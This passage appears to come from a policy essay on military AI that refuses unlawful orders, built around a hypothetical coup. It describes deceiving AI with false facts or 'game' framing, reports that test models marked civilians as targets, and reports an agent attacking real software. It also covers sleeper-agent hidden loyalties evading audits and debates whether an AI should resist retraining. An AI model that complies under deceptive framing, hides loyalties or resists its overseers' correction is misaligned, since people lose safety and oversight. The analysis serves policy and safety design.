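Supporters of machine refusal can reply that officers are poor judges of constitutional law too. The senior commanders in Seoul obeyed plainly unconstitutional orders, and Terry Lakin made the opposite mistake. Even the soldiers who stalled in Seoul may have done so because they didn't want to hurt civilians, not because they had worked out that the orders were illegal. These cases all became known because something went wrong, so they don't show how often officers judge orders correctly.

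Senior officers also have lawyers. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (2026) calls the Judge Advocate General's (JAG) Corps, the military's own legal service, the armed forces' "legal and ethical backbone". In Just Security's *Legal Foundations of Honorable Military Service*, former members of the corps recall advising senior officers on the limits of their authority. Even the top US general, Joint Chiefs chairman Dan Caine, reportedly asked his legal counsel in November 2025 what a commander should do with an unlawful order. According to The Daily Beast, the lawyer told him that the commander should request retirement but not describe this as a protest.

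An officer who objects to an order can also help change it. In 2017 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said that if the president gave him an illegal nuclear order he would say so, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out options. An AI could do the same if its designers let it explain its objection and propose a lawful alternative. It would then do less harm if it mistakenly refused a lawful order, because the commander might still achieve his purpose.

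The fair comparison is therefore between an AI and an officer with a lawyer, but the quality of the legal advice can change. Defense Secretary Hegseth chose new top lawyers for the Army, Navy and Air Force, two of them from the reserves, which broke with tradition. Executive Functions' *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department* assumes that they share his views about the role of law in the military. If so, an officer who asked them about a legally doubtful deployment might get the answer Hegseth wanted. Replacing the lawyers with an AI would not remove the problem, because Hegseth could also influence how the Pentagon configured it.

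An AI that did as well as one officer might still be worse than the chain of command it replaced. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through three officers, each of whom independently recognises and refuses 60 per cent of such orders. The chance that all three obey is

0.4³ = 6.4 per cent.

A single AI would have to catch about 94 per cent of unlawful orders to match the three officers. But if each officer wrongly refuses 5 per cent of lawful orders, at least one of them will refuse a lawful order about 14 per cent of the time. An AI that caught 94 per cent of unlawful orders and wrongly refused only 5 per cent of lawful ones would be better than the officers. The officers' advantage also shrinks if they follow one another's decisions, as they often do in a coup.

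### A test that could settle the comparison

A useful test would give the same orders, documents and time limits to an AI, to officers working alone and to officers with a lawyer. Experts would write new scenarios, because the model's training data may include the old ones. They would pair each unlawful order with a lawful one that differed in a single fact, such as whether the president had signed the proclamation. An AI that refused both would be reacting to a word like "Capitol" rather than to the legal difference between the orders.

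In a test comparing AI with military officers, retired judges, military lawyers and scholars with opposing views would first rule separately on each order. Where nearly all of them agreed, the testers could count how often the AI and the officers refused lawful orders or obeyed unlawful ones. Where the experts split, the testers would record whether the AI or the officer noticed the doubt and sought a ruling. They would also reword each order and rearrange its paragraphs to see whether the answers stayed the same.

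Tests should put the AI in control of a simulated force during a crisis lasting days, with a commander pressing it to act. Asking it for a legal opinion would not be enough, given how badly agents did in the EU experiment. The testers should record every step it takes and any documents it fails to request. Some trials should send the order through several officers, since an AI would replace all of them.

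The test would have to be large. If an AI made no mistakes on 300 lawful orders, researchers could be 95 per cent confident only that it wrongly refuses fewer than 1 per cent of such orders. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between an AI that catches 95 per cent of unlawful orders and officers who catch 90 per cent, they would need about 430 unlawful orders for each. Writing that many realistic orders would be expensive but feasible. Getting hundreds of officers to take part might be harder, since the Pentagon would have to agree to a study that could show how often its commanders would obey an unlawful order.

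## How an AI's legal judgement can be deceived or altered

General Rennick could still get an AI that did well in such a test to help him take Washington, in three ways that better legal reasoning would not prevent. He could lie to it about what had happened, so that it applied the law correctly to events that never took place. He could tell it the operation was an exercise, so that the law seemed not to apply. Or he could have engineers change the AI beforehand, so that it no longer judged orders as it had in the test.

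### Lies about what has happened

Rennick's order begins with the factual claim that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government. Although an AI can read the Insurrection Act, it can't look up whether the defense secretary is a spy.

An AI's legal judgement can be wrong if the facts it is given are false. In December 2025 a Reddit post appeared to show GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new chatbot, answering a question about a commander who ordered a second missile at two survivors clinging to a wrecked boat. The chatbot called the order "unambiguously illegal", and an anonymous military source got a similar answer, according to Straight Arrow News' *The military's new AI says 'hypothetical' boat strike scenario 'unambiguously illegal'*. The answer agrees with the Law of War Manual's rule on the shipwrecked. But the user supplied every fact. If thequest​ion had said that the survivors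 were firing on a nearby ship, the same law might well have allowed the second missile, and the chatbot could not have checked whether the claim was true.

Military models often depend on a platform that someone else runs. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. That is about one target every 86 seconds, which leaves little time to question the platform's maps and files.

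Such records can be wrong without anyone lying. On the first day of the campaign, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 civilians, mostly children. A wall had separated the school from the military compound next door for years. Bloomberg reported that outdated intelligence and over-reliance on Maven played a part, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. These reports don't establish that Claude picked the school. A plotter who controlled what the platform showed a model could cause the same kind of error on purpose.

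Security precautions make the problem worse. An army has good reason to keep its weapons off the public internet, but an AI without internet access can't read the news. Its messages arrive over a military network, much of which its commander may run.

Rennick's lie also discredits anyone who might contradict it. If the AI asks the White House whether foreign agents have taken over, the White House will say no whether or not they have, so the AI learns nothing from the denial. Such a claim might one day be true, and Davidson includes compromised human authority among his hard cases.

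The AI can avoid much of this by first asking whether the order would be lawful if everything the commander said were true. Rennick's order would fail this test. Even if spies had captured the whole cabinet, a corps commander would have no power to occupy the Capitol on his own authority, so the AI could refuse without investigating the spies. To get past this check, Rennick would have to invent an official act that other people could confirm or deny, such as a presidential proclamation or a court ruling.

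### Ways to check a claim

One safeguard is to give the AI several authenticated channels. Suppose it can ask the army's network, the Justice Department and the office that publishes presidential proclamations whether the president has signed one. Suppose also, to use invented numbers, that a plotter has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each channel, and that each channel has a 10 per cent chance of being down in a real emergency.

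| The AI believes the claim if | A false claim gets through | A true claim gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| any one channel confirms it | 27% | 99.9% |
| two of the three confirm it | 2.8% | 97% |
| all three confirm it | 0.1% | 73% |

Requiring two confirmations looks like the best compromise if the channels are independent, as the table assumes. But if an officer on Rennick's staff tells the Justice Department about a proclamation and the department passes the news on, all three channels will carry one man's lie. Authentication can't detect this because, as with a commander's credentials, it proves who sent a message, not whether the message is true.

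The AI could also contact the courts and the legislature directly. If Rennick falsely claimed that a court had approved the deployment, the court's registry could correct him within minutes. But a clerk can't confirm secret intelligence, and may say whatever soldiers want once they reach the registry, so the AI should ask before any vehicle moves. Each outside line also gives foreign hackers another way in. Engineers could reduce that danger by letting the line carry only answers to the AI's questions, not orders, although a hacker could still send a false answer.

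Delay helps against lies about public events. Judges, reporters and members of Congress would quickly contradict a false report that the Supreme Court had ruled. A lie about spies in the cabinet might go undetected for months, so waiting six hours would achieve little. Waiting also goes against the Pentagon's current priorities. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the department's AI strategy of January 2026 aims for an "AI-first" force and stresses the risks of moving too slowly. That strategy is about adopting AI, but commanders influenced by it may not welcome a system that makes them wait.

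### What soldiers see for themselves

Commanders can lie to soldiers too, and most soldiers know less about the law than a language model does, but soldiers can see where they have been sent. A gunner who expects foreign agents at the Capitol and finds clerks and tourists has a reason to doubt his orders. He can tell the driver, who may have heard a different account from a cousin in Washington.

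The size of an army makes a lie hard to keep up. Suppose each of 10,000 soldiers has only one chance in 1,000 of coming across something that exposes it. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995 per cent.

That soldier still has to convince others, and a commander can confiscate phones. Soldiers also believe false rumours, as Terry Lakin did about President Obama's birthplace, so talking to one another helps only if they can tell good evidence from bad.

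An automated corps might see even more than a human one, because every vehicle carries cameras. If Rennick said that armed insurgents held the Capitol and the cameras showed unarmed staff, the AI could detect the conflict. It should therefore judge the order again on arrival and before using force. But all the cameras would feed one system. If someone had deceived that system into classifying the staff as foreign agents, no human driver would be there to disagree.

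### Calling it an exercise

A commander can also describe the facts so that an order seems to raise no legal question, for example by presenting a real attack as an exercise. Armies often rehearse attacks, and an order that would be criminal in Washington may be routine in a training area.

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) gives evidence that the way a scene is labelled can strongly affect whether a model complies. The testing company showed commercial models drone and satellite images, some real and some artificial, and asked them to mark military targets or report whether people were visible. Many complied at once, and calling the scene a game overcame most refusals. According to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in 6 per cent of its responses to drone images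 under ordinary instructions and in 92 per cent when told the scene was a game. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure rose from 36 to 82 per cent. No automated filter blocked any of the requests.

The models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. In one test, the researchers gave the models reports of people, then images of a strike's aftermath, and most models carried on. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped in one run, after strikes on four adults and two small children, and wrote that it was "troubled that I didn't stop sooner", according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*.

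This is only indirect evidence about legal judgement. Vals AI did not specifically evaluate accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in real US military work. It also didn't ask the models to decide on strikes, which they typically refuse to do. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* notes that the researchers tested commercial products, not the versions companies might supply to armed forces. Anthropic objected that the study assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any real operation. Marking a tank isn't unlawful, so the overall compliance rates don't measure willingness to break the law.

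Framing the task as a game also had little effect on one of the worst results. Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school as a target in 22 of 32 trials without the game and 23 of 32 with it. The model mostly didn't refuse even without the game, so there was little refusal for the framing to remove. A model that mistakes a school for a barracks has its facts wrong, so a commander doesn't need to trick it into marking the school as a target.

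The jump in Astra's figure suggests that some refusals depend on whether the model judges the scene to be real. A model that judges it to be a game may shoot even if it can apply the law correctly, because no law forbids shooting at imaginary people. The question to GenAI.mil began "Let's pretend", and the chatbot still identified the illegal order. Pretence may therefore remove a model's reason to refuse an illegal order without impairing its ability to recognise one, though the chatbot was a different model with a different task.

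Recognising that a situation is real may not be enough either. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control of Rogue Hacker AIs* reports that a Claude Mythos agent attacked a real software project during a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent reportedly wavered over whether it was in a simulation, and continued even after concluding that the consequences were real.

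A military AI should therefore judge an order by what the machines would physically do. Armoured vehicles on a public road to the capital are real whatever the commander calls the operation. An exercise mode could enforce this by locking the weapons and confining the vehicles to a training area. If Rennick called his coup an exercise, he would have a corps that couldn't shoot or leave the training area. Ending the exercise would count as a new order and need a new legal check. But live-fire training needs working weapons, so confinement to the training area would then be the only protection.

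An AI that treated every scenario as real would also be easier to test, because it would have no reason to behave differently in the field. It would make a poor opponent in a war game, where someone has to play the side that breaks the rules. The army could use a separate copy, unconnected to any weapon, for that role.

### Changing the judge

If Rennick couldn't deceive the AI, he might try to have it replaced with another company's model. In May 2026, during its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon announced deals to put AI from eight other companies on its classified networks, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Those deals were for "lawful operational use" and had nothing to do with a coup, but a president who disliked one model's refusals could make a similar deal to get a model that didn't refuse.

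A developer can also greatly change what a model refuses to do without any malicious intent. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that in Vals AI's satellite tests, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, picked out a target in only 6 per cent of responses, while the newer Opus 5.5 did so in 92 per cent. Over the same period, the figure for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent. The researchers link Claude's change to the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which they say lacks the earlier version's emphasis on peacefulness. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two Claude models probably differ in many other ways.

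Hidden loyalties are harder to notice, because the AI may already have them when the army receives it. Forethought warns that models with a hidden loyalty could also build it into their successors, until one of them ran an army's robots. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

An AI with a secret loyalty would judge every order correctly until its hidden master gave one, so a tester who only asks it questions may find nothing wrong. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that models researchers had deliberately given a limited secret loyalty evaded audits of this kind. Forethought recommends searching the training data and code, but that would need the developer's help, and a dishonest developer might know far more about its models than the auditors do.

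### Whether the AI should accept retraining

One of Davidson's hard cases is the conflict between accepting retraining and preventing harm. If an AI accepts every change, Rennick can make it serve him by gaining control of its training, but if it resists changes, no one can correct it when its judgement is wrong.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the AI safety researcher Max Harms argues for an AI that defers entirely to its human operators, has no views of its own about how the world should be, and is willing to let them modify it. He points out that philosophers still don't agree on what is good, and that people can understand very little of what drives a machine-learning system. If nobody can verify that an AI's values are right, it is dangerous to let the AI protect them from change.

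Another reason for an AI to accept changes is that the law itself changes. Congress may amend the Insurrection Act, or a court may overturn the decision on which a refusal rests, and an AI that rejected updates would go on applying the old rule. An AI that resisted changes only from plotters would have to know who they are, and it could be deceived. If someone convinced it that the lawful engineers were foreign agents, it would block a correction it needed.

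The argument for an AI resisting retraining is that if it accepts all retraining, every other safeguard is temporary. If the AI refuses Rennick's order on Monday, his engineers could retrain it to obey by Wednesday. Soldiers offer more protection because human allegiance, as Forethought notes, "must be earned and maintained", and no general can change the convictions of 10,000 people overnight. He can dismiss them and recruit others, but that takes time and people would notice.

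Harms has the stronger argument about resistance itself. An AI that hides from its engineers or sabotages their work would be frightening even if it was right, because nobody could tell it from a faulty one. But an AI could accept an irregular update and still report it to several outside offices, taking on no new domestic operations until they replied. That would warn people about Rennick's engineers without stopping their work. Reporting would not help once the retraining was finished, because the new version might see nothing to report.

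### Putting changes under joint control

External controls on changes to the AI are a more reliable solution because they depend less on its willingness to cooperate. Forethought recommends security strong enough to stop even an AI company's senior executives from inserting secret loyalties or gaining unauthorised access to versions without guardrails.

A government could apply the same principle to its own officials. The vehicles could refuse to load a new version of the AI unless, say, the Pentagon, a congressional office and an independent inspector had all signed it. President Trump's June memorandum requires a company to get the government's approval before materially modifying a system, but it doesn't stop the president from ordering the modification himself. A rule requiring three signatures would stop him unless he controlled all three signers.

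Joint control can delay urgent repairs in war. If an enemy finds a flaw that blinds the vehicles, the army needs a repair within hours, but a congressional office may take a week to examine it. An exception for emergencies would help, but Rennick could describe his own update as an urgent repair. The exception could instead allow only a return to a version that all three had already approved. Nobody could then use it to add new loyalties, though the older version might contain the flaw that the enemy was exploiting.

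The signers would also need to watch for gradual change. Suppose they accept any update that lowers the AI's refusal rate for unlawful orders by two percentage points or less. Ten such updates could lower the rate from 95 to 75 per cent. The signers should therefore compare each new version with the one they first approved, as well as with the previous one. Even then, they could detect only changes that their tests measured. If the AI were loyal to one particular person but showed it only when that person gave an order, its score might not change.

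## Who could hold a machine judge to account

Joint control over updates could show that nobody had tampered with an AI's legal judgement, but not that the AI should have the power to judge orders at all. When an officer refuses an order, the army can court-martial him. Lawyers question him about what he knew and why he refused, and a judge decides whether the order was lawful. Captain Rockwood lost his case, but another officer might win, and the country would learn from his acquittal that someone had given an unlawful order.

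An AI that refuses goes through none of this, and it has no career or freedom to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues list other restraints on human officials, such as concern for their reputations, dislike of lawsuits and congressional hearings, and their own morals. An AI built only to do what its user intends would have none of these by default.

A military AI holds no office. Voters elect the president, the Senate confirms generals, and the president and generals all swear an oath to the Constitution. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone exercising "significant authority" under federal law must be appointed as the Constitution requires. An AI that can stop an army corps by refusing an order seems to exercise such authority. The government could reply that the AI is equipment and that the official who approved it holds the authority, but that official may not have known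 which orders it would refuse.

A captain who refuses an order can stop a company at most, but a single AI could decide for the whole force, which gives power to whoever wrote its rules. If an engineer sets it to refuse domestic orders that have a 5 per cent chance of being unlawful, instead of a 50 per cent chance, she changes what a president can do with the army, though voters don't know who she is. The Pentagon complained that a vendor would have a veto, but the same problem would arise if the engineer worked for the Pentagon.

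Supporters of law-following AI partly answer the problem of punishment by pointing to prevention. Immunity and pardons already shield many officials from punishment, so governments rely heavily on preventive measures such as injunctions, oaths and supervision. Designing an AI to follow the law is another such measure.

But punishment also establishes who was responsible. Suppose an AI wrongly refused to shoot down a missile and hundreds of people died. *Law-Following AI* suggests, among other duties, that developers be required to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law. A developer who took that care would not have breached the duty even if its AI misjudged the law, so the victims' families might find nobody to blame.

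### Whether refusal is only a negative power

Defenders of machine refusal reply that it is only a negative power, since an AI that refuses an order can't send the troops anywhere else. Courts can already block government actions and soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, and people don't usually see either power as a threat to democracy.

The comparison with courts is weaker than it looks. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 78 that the judiciary was the least dangerous branch because it had neither force nor will, only judgement. A court that forbids a deployment needs soldiers to comply, whereas an AI that judges the order and also controls the vehicles can stop the deployment itself.

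A single soldier's refusal also differs from an AI's, because an officer can replace the soldier. Soldiers who refuse orders together, intending to override lawful authority, commit the crime of mutiny. An AI running a corps has no such intent, but its refusal leaves the commander as powerless as if every soldier had mutinied.

Withholding force can also help decide who governs. On 6 January 2021 a crowd attacked the Capitol while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's election, and the Pentagon took hours to send the National Guard. Just Security considered the possibility that officials delayed because they worried about how President Trump might exploit the presence of troops. They authorised the deployment only after he announced at 4:17 p.m. that he did not favour the occupation of the building continuing. If that explanation is right, officials who may have been trying to protect the transfer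 of power left Congress exposed by delaying.

An AI's power to refuse orders can also shape the orders a commander gives. If the AI explains what would make an order acceptable, the commander will probably rewrite the order to fit. That is often desirable, as in General Hyten's account of how he would handle an illegal nuclear order. But it gives the people who wrote the AI's rules influence over what the army does, as well as what it doesn't do.

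An AI's power to refuse an order is limited if somebody else can do the job or overrule the refusal in time. An army that has replaced most of its soldiers with AI may have nobody else to do the job, so it matters a great deal who can overrule the AI.

### The override dilemma

If nobody can overrule the AI, it has the final say in the cases it decides. Even if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court all agreed that it had misread the Insurrection Act, the AI corps would not deploy until engineers changed the software. But if somebody can overrule the AI, a plotter only has to take over that person's position or coerce them.

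In the version of General Rennick's coup where he has no memo from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the AI refuses his order, and he looks for a way to override it.

If only the president can override the AI, Rennick has to persuade or threaten her, and a loyal president who was free to act would stop him. But the override is of limited use, because a competent AI would carry out the deployment anyway if she had given it a legal basis by validly invoking the Insurrection Act. She needs the override only when the AI considers an order illegal despite her approval. In some of those cases the AI will be mistaken, but others will be self-coups, where the override removes the protection entirely.

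If a court held the override, Rennick would need to convince a judge of his story about foreign intelligence. A judge who asked for proof of a presidential decision would find none. Rennick's best chance would be an urgent hearing with no opponent present, before a judge he had chosen. The rules should therefore require the court to hear from the White House or Congress before releasing the machines. This requirement would slow the response to a real insurrection, and judges might decline to rule on a military question.

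A vote in Congress would be much harder for him to get. His plan to jam its communications would work against him, because members who can't communicate can't vote to release the corps. With everyone present, he would need 218 representatives and 51 senators, far more people than a few loyal guards could coerce. A legislature can act quickly, as South Korea's National Assembly did when it voted two hours and 40 minutes after President Yoon declared martial law. The US Congress might be slower, because it has two chambers and its members are often far from Washington.

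A congressional override also faces a legal obstacle. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president. An override might therefore need the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to defeat a veto.

A combined system could require any two of the president, the court and Congress to agree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the time available a plotter has a 10 per cent chance of controlling the president, a 10 per cent chance of controlling the court and a 2 per cent chance of controlling a majority in Congress. If these chances are independent, he has about a 1.4 per cent chance of controlling at least two of the three. A president planning a self-coup needs only one more, so her chance is about 12 per cent. Under a presidential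 override, it would be 100 per cent.

Requiring two approvals also makes it harder to correct the AI when it has wrongly refused an order. If the president could respond in time in 95 per cent of real emergencies, the court in 80 per cent and Congress in 40 per cent, at least two of them could respond in about 85 per cent.

| Who can overrule the AI | Rennick, under a loyal president | A president attempting a self-coup | A real emergency that the AI has misjudged |
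| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nobody | fails | fails, if the AI judges correctly | no remedy until someone changes the AI |
| the president | fails, unless he coerces her | succeeds | she can correct it within minutes |
| a court | fails, unless he deceives or controls the judges | depends on the judges | may take hours |
| Congress | fails while he jams its communications | fails, unless a majority supports her | may take days |
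| any two of these | fails, unless he gets two | needs one ally | usually takes hours |

The combination is the best of these options for deployments inside the country, where a delay of a few hours is usually acceptable. It doesn't remove the dilemma, because two captured institutions can still release the machines, as the Supreme Court and Congress might have done in Honduras.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast quoted in *Law-Following AI*, suggests that military AI could stay out of ambiguous constitutional crises and leave them to the human military. Human troops could then still carry out an order the AI refused, so nobody would need a way to force the AI to act. But the country would have to keep a human army large enough to handle an insurrection, and governments may be reluctant to pay for one once machines can do the work.

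### Whether Congress could make AI reject the president's reading

A president might argue that no override should be necessary, because the Constitution lets him decide what the law means for his own branch. *Law-Following AI* asks whether Congress could still require executive-branch AI to reject his interpretation, but does not answer the question.

Congress has a good textual argument that it can require military AI to refuse unlawful orders. The Constitution gives it power to make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". It used that power to enact the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which requires soldiers to obey lawful orders and doesn't exempt the president's orders from having to be lawful. A statute requiring military AI to refuse unlawful orders would extend the same principle to machines.

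An early case also helps Congress. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorised the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration told captains to seize ships coming from those ports too. Captain George Little seized a ship coming from a French port, and in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court made him pay damages, because the president's instructions could not make an unauthorised seizure lawful. If a captain could be wrong to rely on the president's reading of a statute, Congress can plausibly require that software not rely on it either.

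In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. An AI that held the president to a clear statutory limit would be enforcing the kind of limit that judges have enforced before.

The case for the president begins with Article II, which gives him the executive power, makes him commander in chief and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. He can't execute a law without interpreting it. *Law-Following AI* cites Michael Stokes Paulsen's 1994 article *The Most Dangerous Branch*, which goes further by defending the executive's own power to say what the law is. In February 2025 President Trump ordered all executive-branch employees to follow his and the attorney general's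 opinions on the law. An AI that applied a different reading would act as a rival legal office inside his branch that he couldn't persuade or dismiss.

The president could also invoke his authority as commander of the military. Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866) that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". A system that halted an attack because it disagreed with the president's legal view might do that. Congress could answer that no president has a right to any particular weapon, so it may buy AI with limits or buy none. That answer is less convincing if the AI runs the whole army, because limiting the AI would then limit the president's command.

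Congress's case is strongest where a court has already ruled against the president in the dispute, since most lawyers accept that he must comply. It is also strong where a statute sets a plain condition, such as the proclamation that the Insurrection Act requires. It is weakest where the statute is unclear and the AI follows its own reading over the president's. No legislator or judge would have chosen that reading, so the statute would in effect take the power to interpret the law from an elected president and give it to a machine.

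Congress already protects some legal judgement inside the executive branch. A nominee for Army general counsel told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the general counsel can issue opinions binding the whole department, while respecting the independence that statute gives the Army's Judge Advocate General. Protect Democracy wants Congress to do more to insulate military lawyers from political pressure. These lawyers give independent advice but can't stop a corps from acting. Their position gives clearer support for letting an AI warn a commander than for letting it refuse his orders.

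A more modest statute could require the AI to accept the president's interpretation only if he had disclosed it. According to Just Security, the Trump administration released the OLC memo justifying its Venezuela operation almost immediately, but had not yet released its opinion on the strikes against suspected drug boats. An AI that followed a secret opinion would apply law that few outsiders could check. If the president first had to send congressional leaders any opinion authorising force inside the country, he would keep his power to interpret the law, but Rennick would find it harder to use a memo that nobody else had seen.

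### Keeping one judge from steering every system

Relying on courts instead of the president would concentrate power in judges. *Law-Following AI* describes a hypothetical in which a single district judge's ruling changes how every law-following AI interprets a statute. The more such systems do, the more pressure people will put on judges. Even if every judge acted in good faith, a ruling based on one judge's unusual legal philosophy could affect the whole army the same day.

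Under the proposal, randomly drawn panels of district judges would hear these disputes first. The idea comes partly from election law, where Congress sends certain cases to three judges because the results need unusual public acceptance. Requiring a majority makes one judge's eccentric view less likely to prevail.

How much a panel helps depends on how common the mistaken view is. Under the table's assumptions, each judge on a randomly chosen panel either holds the view or doesn't, and the majority decides.

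| Share of judges who hold a mistaken view | One random judge adopts it | Three judges adopt it | Five judges adopt it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% |

Panels protect very well against a mistake that few judges would make, but they are useless when most judges would make it. Their benefit is also larger than the first column shows, because without random selection a plotter could look for a judge who agreed with him. The first panel's ruling should stand unless a higher court reverses it, so that he cannot keep filing until he draws a panel he likes.

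The design of the AI matters as much as the choice of judges. American district judges do not bind one another, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court sharply limited their power to issue orders protecting people outside a case. An AI could undo that limit by treating every new opinion as the law for all its copies. Designers could instead have it obey a district court's order in the case it covers, and change its general reading of a statute only after a ruling by an appeals court or the random panel. A single judge could still stop Rennick's corps without changing the rules for every other unit.

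### What each remedy answers

Publicly enacted rules address the worry that power passes to unelected rule-writers. If Congress debated which laws the AI should apply, when it should refuse an order and who could override a refusal, voters would know whom to blame. But engineers would still influence how the AI interpreted those rules. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Law-Following AI*, argues that law is legitimate only when its interpreters are democratically appointed or open to democratic criticism. So Congress should also publish the tests and thresholds for domestic deployments, though it could keep those for combat secret so that an enemy couldn't learn how to make the machines stop.

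Recording an AI's reasons partly replaces questioning an officer. Forethought wants the government to log its use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records. It thinks AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people because they "think out loud" and create records automatically. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, as Posner warned, but a log could still show which documents it requested and whether it received a proclamation. The government would have to keep the logs itself, because its contracts often forbid AI companies from retaining data.

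Human refusals are not always public. If a commander who received an unlawful order quietly retired, as the Joint Chiefs' lawyer advised, the public might never learn of the order. An AI that sent Congress a record of every domestic order it refused would reveal more than that commander, though no one could cross-examine it about its character or courage.

Rapid judicial review can vindicate an AI's refusal, as a court-martial might vindicate an officer's, and it lets judges correct a wrongful one. Ordinary lawsuits are far too slow. The final rulings in Anthropic's two cases came 177 and 206 days after Defense Secretary Hegseth's formal determination. Courts can act sooner in urgent cases, as the California court did when it issued the preliminary injunction described in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. A panel of judges always on duty would be faster still. It should review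 doubtful orders that the AI intends to obey as well as those it refuses, because if obeying an order helps a coup succeed, there may be no independent court left to hear the case.

The legislature would use audits to check whether the people who built and configured the AI had followed the enacted rules. Forethought recommends giving the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, more capacity to examine national security AI. It also suggests that systems automatically flag suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or a body like the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court barred the head of the audit office from exercising executive power because Congress could remove him, so he could inspect the AI but probably couldn't hold an override key.

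Audits also depend on politics. In October, O'Brien argued in *The First Military Investigation* that if Democrats won both houses, Congress should investigate how the Pentagon had used AI in war planning and operations, mainly against Iran. A committee run by the president's party might be less interested. Congress could reduce that problem by requiring the audits every year and giving the minority party access to the results.

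Using models from several suppliers answers only the complaint that one system decides for the whole force, but it can also provide a way round a mistaken refusal. A military software executive writing for War on the Rocks describes how Hugging Face, an AI company, tried to analyse a cyberattack with commercial models. Their safety systems couldn't distinguish the defenders from the attacker and blocked the work, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A commander whose model wrongly refused during a missile attack would want the same option, but so would Rennick. Switching models for a domestic operation should therefore require the same approvals as an override.

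None of these measures makes an AI punishable. Congress could instead make a named official certify each version after testing, with criminal penalties for a knowingly false certificate. American law similarly requires chief executives to personally certify their companies' financial reports. The official would have a strong reason to investigate problems before signing, but would not deserve prison for an error that no reasonable test would have revealed, so part of the gap in responsibility would remain.

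### Laws and orders so far

The US government has started to regulate how its AI behaves, mainly through presidential instructions. In July 2025 Trump barred agencies from buying models that were not ideologically "neutral", according to Techdirt. His June 2026 memorandum required national security systems to comply with applicable laws but left open whether they could refuse orders. A future president could withdraw either instruction. The neutrality rule might also discourage lawful refusals, because an official could describe an AI that rejected the president's legal argument as partisan.

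Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) reported in July, in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, that senators were taking steps to restrict how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. Forethought says that general-purpose AI in the military is not specifically regulated. It suggests requiring government AI to follow the law or, at a minimum, not to help undermine the constitutional order.

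A statute would also need a way to stop an agency from quietly replacing a model that follows the law with one that obeys any order. *Law-Following AI* suggests making the government run its AI agents only on chips that reject uncertified software. If Rennick's engineers then copied an uncertified model onto the corps's computers, it wouldn't run. But whoever issued the certificates could disable the army's AI, so Congress would have to decide who could overrule that body as well.
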